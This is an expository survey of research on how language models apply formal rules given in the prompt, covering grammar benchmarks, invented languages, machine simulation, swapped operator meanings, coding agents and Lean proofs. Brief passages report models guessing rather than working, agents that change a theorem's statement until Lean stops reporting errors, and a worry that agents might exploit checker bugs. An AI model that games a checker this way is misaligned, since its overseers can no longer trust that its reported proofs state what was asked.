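Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, gave eight language models a context-free grammar and a string, and asked whether the grammar generates the string. They used 200 random grammars, each with up to 500 rules that replace a grammar symbol with two others, and up to 500 that replace one with a symbol of the string. The strings had up to 50 symbols. With shorter names, the rules that matter in one of their examples are:

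- S → AB
- A → CA
- A → r
- B → s
- C → p
- C → q

The string is pqqrs. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, listed the ways of splitting it into a part for A and a part for B, and found a derivation:

S → AB → CAB → CCAB → CCCAB → pqqrs

The last arrow stands for five replacements. The model also had to ignore the grammar's other rules, which don't help with this string.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 mini scored 63.4%, and the larger GPT-4.1 only 53.9%, because it rejected most strings. As the number of two-symbol rules approached 500, all eight models fell to chance or below. Accuracy also dropped quickly as the strings grew, with the turning point between 5 and 15 symbols. These scores probably overstate the models' ability, because the invalid strings were random sequences, which are easier to reject than near misses like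 those of Butoi and colleagues.

A standard parser needs a number of steps proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length. With 500 rules, that is about 62,500 steps for a string of 5 symbols and 62.5 million for one of 50. An ordinary program can do this in seconds, but a language model can't write out that many steps. But as the strings got longer, the models' written reasoning peaked at only about a tenth of the permitted length and then became shorter.

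The GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, switched from building derivations to guessing from superficial features at about the string length where the peak occurred. Petty and colleagues identified this switch by having GPT-5 classify the answers. One model rejected a string for lacking a symbol that appears nowhere in the grammar. The string was in fact invalid, so the answer counted as correct.

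OpenAI hides o3's reasoning, but o3 also wrote less on longer strings, and Petty and colleagues infer that it was "quiet quitting". Its accuracy fell at the same time, which makes guessing the more likely explanation. Shorter reasoning alone would be weak evidence, since a model can sometimes correctly reject a long string quickly, for example when no valid string starts with its first symbol.

Petty and colleagues also trained two small open models on grammars, strings and correct answers, but the models' accuracy did not improve. This result fits the theoretical limit on recognising context-free languages, since the models had to answer without intermediate steps.

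### Writing in a language the model has just met

*Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) tested newer models on a language for controlling a robot, whose grammar was in the prompt. Its programs move and turn the robot, pick up objects, repeat blocks of commands and choose between blocks. The researchers replaced all the keywords with meaningless ones such as "v_xkqm" and allowed blocks to nest up to ten deep. The models had three tasks: judging whether a program was well formed, writing a program that brings the robot to a given end state, and turning detailed English instructions into a program. The table gives percentages.

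| Model | Correct judgements | Reached the end state | Instructions: well formed | Instructions: right effect | Instructions: same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 92.0 | 76.5 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0 | 96.5 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.5 | 90.0 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a well-formed program every time when it only had to reach an end state, but 68.5% of the time when it had to follow instructions. It could evidently use the basic grammar. A model can probably reach most end states with a few commands in a row, whereas following the instructions requires particular nesting. In a separate test of MiMo-V2-Flash, the share of well-formed programs fell from 42% at depth 2 to 10% at depth 20, and the share with the right structure fell from 39% to 0.5%.

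In the last column, a program with the right effect still fails if its structure differs from that of the reference program. GPT-5-mini's 6% therefore doesn't mean that it misunderstood nearly all the instructions.

Li and colleagues conclude that models depend on familiar keywords and do much worse without them, but their comparison gives little support for this. With ordinary keywords, MiMo-V2-Flash wrote 49 well-formed programs out of 200, and with meaningless ones it wrote 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

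Familiarity had a clearer effect on translation between invented languages. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) used grammars in which each rule gives matching phrases in two languages. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as grammars grew from 25 rules towards 10,000, and less steeply as sentences grew from 3 to 50 words.

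Changing the word order of the target language made almost no difference, so GPT-5 could apply rules that rearrange a sentence. Its performance depended much more on the script. It did best with Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic, even worse with Hebrew, and very badly with Hebrew that included vowel marks. The rules are equally complex in every script, so a system that only applied the rules would do equally well in all of them. The cause may be how models divide rare scripts into tokens, as Rahmani suspected for strings in Python. The most common errors were picking the wrong word from the target vocabulary, inventing a word, and leaving a word untranslated, which also suggests that models had more trouble with words than with grammar.

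### Simulating machines step by step

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* tests whether models can carry out procedures spelled out in the prompt. Its benchmark, ChomskyBench, has 115 tasks, ranging from finite automata to Turing machines. A question may list a machine's moves and an input, then require several results, such as the number of steps and the final state. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

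The benchmark divides the context-free level into deterministic tasks, where a stack machine never has more than one possible move, and non-deterministic tasks, where it may have to choose between moves, as with palindromes, because nothing marks the middle. The researchers tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 12. An extra row gives DeepSeek V3.1's score when a question counted as correct if at least one of 32 tries was correct.

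| Model | Regular | Context-free, deterministic | Context-free, non-deterministic | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.7 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, 32 tries | 13.6 | 46.2 | 64.7 | 44.4 | 30.4 |

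Only Qwen3-235B fits the researchers' report that performance falls strictly from each level of the hierarchy to the next. GPT-5 did worst on deterministic context-free tasks and better at both higher levels. DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the regular tasks, which need the least memory, even with 32 tries. The classes are also small, and the gap between o3's best and worst scores is only about three questions, so chance could explain it.

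The reported averages, 27.8% for o3 and 20.0% for GPT-5, are slightly too high. The scores in the individual classes are consistent with 24, 29, 21, 28 and 23 questions, which add up to 125. Of these, o3 answered 32 correctly, or 25.6%. Dividing 32 by 115 gives the reported 27.8%. GPT-5's average should likewise be 18.4%.

Some of the failures may be the fault of the questions. The paper prints one as a sample, about a machine that should recognise palindromes of even length by marking matching letters at the two ends. It should replace an a at the start with X, find the matching a at the end and replace it with Z, then return for the next pair. For b, the marks are Y and W. The input is abba. The listed moves have two defects:

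- When the machine is looking for a matching a and reads one, the question lists two different moves. It can leave the a and go right, or replace it with Z and go left. The moves for b have the same conflict.
- The question lists no move for a machine that reads Z or W. After marking the outer pair, the machine can't deal with the inner one.

If the machine starts on the first letter, no sequence of the listed moves makes it accept abba. The program that computes the official answer resolves the conflict by "context", which isn't defined in the question. A model that followed the listed moves exactly could therefore be marked wrong. The researchers had two teams check every task against each other's programs, but agreement between two programs doesn't guarantee that the question includes all the rules. One faulty sample doesn't show how common such faults are, but it makes the low scores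 hard to interpret.

Accuracy also fell steeply as inputs got longer, which fits the results on grammars. When DeepSeek V3.1 had more tries at each question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 12.5% with one try to 39.1% with 32, or about five percentage points per doubling. The researchers estimate that reaching 90% would take more than 10,000 tries. But someone would still have to pick out the correct answer, and the most common of the 32 answers was correct for only 17.4% of questions.

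The same model's average appeared to rise from 12.5% to 13.9% when it reasoned at length before answering. Nearly all of this gain comes from the error in the averages, since 16 correct answers out of 125 is 12.8%.

Ordinary programs solved each task in under a millisecond. On average, o3 took 21 to 77 seconds, depending on the class, and the slowest model took about six minutes on context-sensitive tasks. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the time people needed to write the programs. Still, it shows that simulating a machine in text is wasteful when a language model could write a program to do the same thing.

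### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Researchers give familiar symbols new meanings to test whether models follow stated rules or habits from training. A made-up language doesn't test this in the same way, because the model has no old meanings to override. In Python, for example, one line of code can swap the names of two built-in functions, so that "print" measures length and "len" prints. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone et al., 2023) reported that language models did not recognise such swaps, and that larger models did worse. More training data can strengthen the habit of using the original meanings, so increasing model size alone does not fix the problem.

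*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* extends the idea to a whole language. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, gives a model a small version of the language C, a complete set of formal rules for executing it, and a program. The model has to give the final values of the variables. In one version of the rules, pairs of operators swap meanings: + with −, * with /, and > with <. Take this program:

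n = 8; k = 2; if (n > k) { ans = n + k } else { ans = n * k }

- With the usual meanings, 8 is greater than 2, so the program adds and ans is 10.
- With the swapped meanings, the test asks whether 8 is less than 2. It isn't, so the program goes to the second branch. There * means division, and ans is 4.
- A model that remembers the change to + but forgets the change to > will answer 6.

In another version, unfamiliar symbols from an ancient Caucasian script replace the operators and keywords. The model has to look up every symbol in the rules, but none has an old meaning that could mislead it. The table gives the percentage of programs for which each model found the correct final values. People wrote the short programs, which have a median length of 19 lines, and a random generator produced the long ones, which have a median length of 794.

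| Model | Short: usual | Short: swapped | Short: new symbols | Long: usual | Long: swapped | Long: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | – | – | – |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 69 | 26 | 49 |

On short programs, o3-mini's score fell 16 points when the symbols were new and 59 points when familiar symbols had their meanings swapped. Both versions require the model to use the stated rules, so the much larger drop with swapped symbols is good evidence that the usual meanings interfere. The models probably did not misread the notation, because most of them matched single rules to English descriptions almost perfectly. Reasoning step by step did not help weaker models with the swapped symbols. GPT-4o mini scored 78% with the usual meanings and 2% with swapped ones when it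 reasoned this way.

Gemini 2.5 Pro largely overcame the habit on short programs, where it lost only three points when the operators were swapped. On long programs its score fell from 69% to 26%, which suggests that it could follow the new meanings but not keep applying them over hundreds of lines. The way the rules were written also mattered. The figures in the table are for a notation with fairly large steps. With a notation that breaks each calculation into smaller steps, QwQ 32B scored 7% instead of 71% on short programs with swapped operators, although both sets of rules define the same language.

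In the benchmark, models must also write out the complete execution, with every rule and every intermediate state. Only four of the 11 models ever got one entirely right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 35% with swapped operators, and scored 32% with the usual ones, so its difficulty there was the length of the answer rather than the new meanings.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) uses an easier task that doesn't require calculating final values. The model only has to predict whether a program runs without an error and, if not, which rule it breaks. The errors include dividing by zero and using a variable before declaring it. On short programs, DeepSeek-Qwen, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, scored 99% with the usual meanings, 98% with new symbols and 77% with swapped operators.

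Division by zero may account for most of this drop. It occurs in a sixth of the programs, so a model that got all of those wrong and the rest right would score 83%. Marinov and colleagues report that models did worse on this error after the swap. To detect it, a model has to treat * as division and / as an operator that can't cause the error.

But habit does not explain all the failures. The models also had trouble following unfamiliar rules when the symbols had no old meanings. Across all the models on short programs, the median drop was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 points with new symbols, and most models did worse with the new symbols. The scoring also adds to the failures, because a model that finds the right error but cites the wrong rule number gets no credit.

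### Letting the model write a program

The experiments so far required models to apply the rules in text. A model that could run code could instead write a parser or an interpreter once and use it for the repetitive work. The model would still have to understand the rules, but it would not have to apply them itself thousands of times without error.

The closest evidence comes from programming languages designed to be awkward. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of cells and change the numbers in them. In Befunge-98, the program is a grid, and execution can move across it in four directions. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports that models that solved all 80 of its problems in Python solved at most 11.2% of them in such languages, a score OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98.

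Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to coding agents that could edit files and run programs. GPT-5.4 now solved all 80 problems in Befunge-98 and averaged 99.7% over four languages, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. Weaker agents gained much less, and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%.

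The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the difficult languages instead of writing it by hand. They then ran the result and corrected the generator. On one problem, Opus wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, and the program failed. It then wrote a generator that produced a 24,500-character program, which passed every test. A generator can name each cell and reuse pieces that work, so the agent doesn't have to track positions in a long row of symbols.

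To test whether this mattered, the researchers told both agents to write the code directly. The table gives the number of Brainfuck problems solved out of 80.

| Agent | Python generator | JavaScript generator | Rust generator | Direct writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |

The agents could run their code in the last column too, so feedback alone does not explain the high scores. Moving the bookkeeping into a program in a familiar language raised them. But Brainfuck and Befunge date from the 1990s, and the models had probably seen descriptions of them in training. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about a grammar that exists only in the prompt, since the agent would also have no ready-made interpreter for testing its understanding of that grammar.

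Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. Written advice to build generators did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. With a small library of working generator code, Sonnet solved 64. The same library raised GPT-5.4 mini's total from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 4 to 7.

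## Computer-checked proofs in Lean

A coding agent can test a program, but passing the tests doesn't show that the program is correct for every input. A proof can cover every case, and a computer can check proofs written in the language Lean. Because the checker rejects every faulty step, a finished proof is weak evidence of how well a model follows the rules unaided. The checker also doesn't verify that the theorem expresses what its author meant.

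### How Lean checks a proof

A proof of modus ponens takes two lines:

```
theorem modus_ponens (A B : Prop) (h : A → B) (a : A) : B :=
  h a
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any propositions A and B, B holds given a proof h of "A implies B" and a proof a of A. The second line, "h a", is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "A implies B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so applying h to a gives a proof of B. A small program called the kernel works out what "h a" proves and confirms that it is B. The kernel would reject "a h" because a is not a function.

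Longer proofs mostly use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof. For example, the tactic "decide" can prove 2 + 2 = 4. According to the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean*, it builds a very short proof, which the kernel checks by evaluating the equation. A faulty tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel, including code written by language models, "untrusted search".

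The kernel can have bugs too, and AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, together with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular, but the same bug is unlikely to occur in several independently written kernels. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* having seen no agent try this without being asked to.

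### Learning from the checker

Models first learn Lean from existing code, above all Mathlib, the main community library, which has about 2.5 million lines. This teaches them the notation and the names of known results, but the library contains only finished proofs. In Gold's terms it is a text, with no invalid strings. The checker can supply the missing labels:

1. The model writes many attempts at each theorem in a large collection.
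2. Lean accepts or rejects each attempt.
3. Training makes the accepted attempts more probable, and the model tries again.

Lean checks the strings a model tends to write, including its typical mistakes. This makes its labels more useful than those of Gold's informant, which apply to strings that a teacher has chosen. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof with such labels, and its Lean proofs reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, 2026).

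*Compile to Compress* (2026) also uses Lean's error messages in training, because a rejection alone doesn't show what went wrong. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems, three messages accounted for 52% of one prover's errors. They reported that a tactic for inequalities had failed, a name did not exist, or part of the theorem was still unproved. Since very different faulty proofs produce the same few messages, a model has fewer kinds of repair to learn.

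### Three very large proofs

In 2026, AI agents wrote Lean proofs several times the size of Mathlib.

| Theorem | Lines of Lean | Definitions behind the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | Basic arithmetic |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 lines outside Mathlib |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | Already in Mathlib |

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and Claude's Lean proof follows a simplified form of it, so the mathematics was not new. Dozens of agents wrote the Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people commented on priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

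Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that stores all the statements in a graph. An agent proves one statement at a time, assuming the statements below it in the graph, and the main theorem is proved once every statement below it has been proved. The platform kept track of what had been proved, as the checking program had done for BART on propositional problems.

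The agents were still making reasoning mistakes on the last day, when one approved a false lemma. Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, an agent found that it had approved a different false lemma because it had cancelled a map on the wrong side of an equation. Lean would not have accepted a proof of either lemma, but the agents could have wasted a lot of time looking for one.

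The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. If an author without a checker made an error in only one of every 100,000 results, a proof of this size would still contain five or six errors. The total doesn't show how many attempts Lean rejected.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalize the classification in Lean. Most of the problems the formalization exposed in the published arguments were minor, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, so transcribing the literature would not have been enough. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*,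 by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes the alternative route that the Lean proof takes for this theorem.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was new mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on four grounds:

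1. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several kernels, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also ran a separate check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind it. Rubinstein later confirmed a version with only 76,000 lines, so the length of a machine-written proof is a poor measure of how much argument the theorem needs. Rubinstein's guide for human readers ran to 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses, so mathematicians could be sure of the result before they could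 follow the argument.

### How reliable models are on their own

Klingner and colleagues tested 14 models on 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 from miniCTX, where new definitions and lemmas come before each theorem. The models had either 32 independent attempts at a problem or 32 rounds in which they saw Lean's error messages and revised the proof. With revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 92% of the miniF2F problems and Claude Opus 4.7 proved 86% of the miniCTX problems. With independent attempts, the figures were 86% and 64%.

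Klingner and colleagues' miniCTX results don't support their conclusion that revision consistently works better than independent attempts. Seven models did better with revision, two did equally well and five did worse, including Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 24 percentage points lower. The researchers suspect that smaller models lose track of earlier errors when the messages are long. The samples are also small, so a difference of two percentage points is a single problem.

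Three models trained specially for Lean did reasonably well on miniF2F but very badly on miniCTX. With independent attempts, they scored more than 20 points below the next worst model. Klingner and colleagues suggest that these models had overfitted to problems that come without new definitions. Two of the three gave nearly identical answers every time, probably because a setting for randomness had not taken effect. Making 32 attempts therefore helped them little more than making one, so the size of the gap is unreliable. The third model, Leanstral, also fell behind, which is better evidence of overfitting.

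Models' first attempts at writing Lean have improved quickly, at least for theorem statements without proofs. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Their figures imply that about 95% of the first attempts by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled, compared with at most 43% for the older GPT-5.2. Writing a proof is harder because it needs many correct steps in a row.

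Several studies sorted the failures by type. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) looked at translated statements. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tested proofs about software that depend on a project's own definitions, and *Magenta* (2026) tested proofs of 30 competition problems. The table gives each type as a percentage of the failures in that test.

| Study | Model | Task | Unknown names | Syntax errors | Type mismatches |
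|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures* | GPT-5.4 | University-level statements | 34.4 | 11.9 | – |
| *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures* | GPT-5.4 | Competition statements | 10.1 | 48.4 | – |
| *VeriSoftBench* | Gemini 3 Pro | Software proofs | 48.9 | – | 11.0 |
| *Magenta* | Codex | Competition proofs | 15.3 | 0.7 | 45.9 |

The studies define their categories differently, so only large differences between their results are informative. Unknown names are common where a task depends on a large library or on unfamiliar definitions. A typical error is writing "SimpleGroup" where Mathlib has "IsSimpleGroup". In VeriSoftBench, such names were about equally common whether the model received the whole project or a selection from it, so the amount of irrelevant text was probably not the main cause. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) and *MathAdv* (2026) also report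 many invented names, and *MathAdv* reports that many failed proofs start from a reasonable mathematical idea.

A model that invents a name has failed to recall the library. A type mismatch is closer to breaking a rule, because it often means the model used a fact about one kind of object where the proof needed a fact about another. Syntax errors are the easiest to remove with feedback. In Magenta, 54.7% of the checks that Leanstral ran while working on a proof returned an error or a tool failure. Syntax errors made up 8.2% of these failures, but only 0.8% of the failures in the proofs it finally submitted.

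Some names that seem invented may instead be outdated, because Mathlib keeps changing. *LeanCat* (2025) lists version mismatches among the causes of failure on its problems. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair. A model that has learned an older version faces much the same problem as one given a familiar programming language with altered rules, though Lean reports an error when a name no longer exists.

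### When the theorem says something else

The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives no natural number. Lean nevertheless gives every subtraction a result, and for natural numbers it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Consider the statement that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers a and b. With a = 3 and b = 5:

3 − 5 + 5 = 0 + 5 = 5, which is not 3.

Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody can prove it without adding the condition that b is at most a or switching to integers. A statement that is false in ordinary arithmetic can also be provable in Lean. For example, a − (a + 1) is ordinarily −1, but Lean can prove that it equals 0 for every natural number a.

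The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, gives a similar example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A version of the theorem that covers all natural numbers compiles but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Such an error becomes apparent when every attempt at a proof fails.

A mistranslated statement that happens to be true is more dangerous than a false one, because a model can prove it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function f on a non-empty compact set reaches its maximum, which means that there is a point x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If a translator reverses the order of the quantifiers, the statement says that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivial because x can be y itself. A model could prove this at once, and nothing in Lean's output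 would show that the statement no longer expressed the original theorem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) likewise notes that a translation that changes "odd" to "prime" can still compile.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often translations go wrong. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each rated it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent based on GPT-5.2 translated the 227 statements and could search the library and read Lean's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% were accepted. Three human reviewers examined the 67 that compiled but were rejected. A majority judged 54 of them unfaithful (23.8% of all the statements) and the other 13 faithful.

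Lean's feedback contributed to the problem. It accounted for most of the increase in translations that compiled, but nearly half of those additional translations failed the test of meaning. An agent that keeps editing until the errors disappear can remove them by changing the theorem.

*LeanSide* (2026) found the same effect in a system that translates students' proof steps. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The translator had instructions to preserve students' mistakes, but some mistakes stopped the code from compiling, and the system's repair loop corrected them, removing errors that the students needed to see.

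Newer models seem to do much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, and a further review classified only 4 of their 54 rejected translations as real errors. That is less than 1% of the 454 translations, but the true rate is probably higher because the review covered only rejections. In two human audits of earlier systems, 5 of 116 accepted translations were unfaithful. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewing models, so it was reviewing its own translations. Lean gives some independent support for the low figure, since it proved nine pairs of translations equivalent that the judge had graded differently.

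No detection method is fully reliable. In a random sample from another system, Zhang and colleagues' criterion matched the majority judgment of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases, while pairs of reviewers agreed on only 76 to 91% of cases. A more objective method is to prove in Lean that a new translation and a trusted one imply each other. A search found such proofs for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations. Its failure to find proofs for the other 70 doesn't show that their meanings differ.

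The safest approach is to fix the statement before the proof begins. A tool called comparator takes a file that contains only the intended statement and Lean's permitted axioms, and checks that the finished proof proves that statement using only those axioms. Anthropic used it for Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Lean community used it for the Riemann hypothesis. With comparator, people have to read only the statement and the definitions it uses. A badly chosen definition in the middle of the Fermat proof can't weaken the conclusion, because the final statement doesn't use it.

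Without such a check, the words "proved in Lean" can mislead. Buzzard reports on Xena that OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The code for one paper, on a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, proves only a corollary.

Fixing the statement helps less when its definitions are long and new. The classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no definition describes the wrong group, because the theorem says that every finite simple group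 is on the list and would be false if the real group were missing. But if a definition were too broad and also covered other groups, the theorem would only become easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof.
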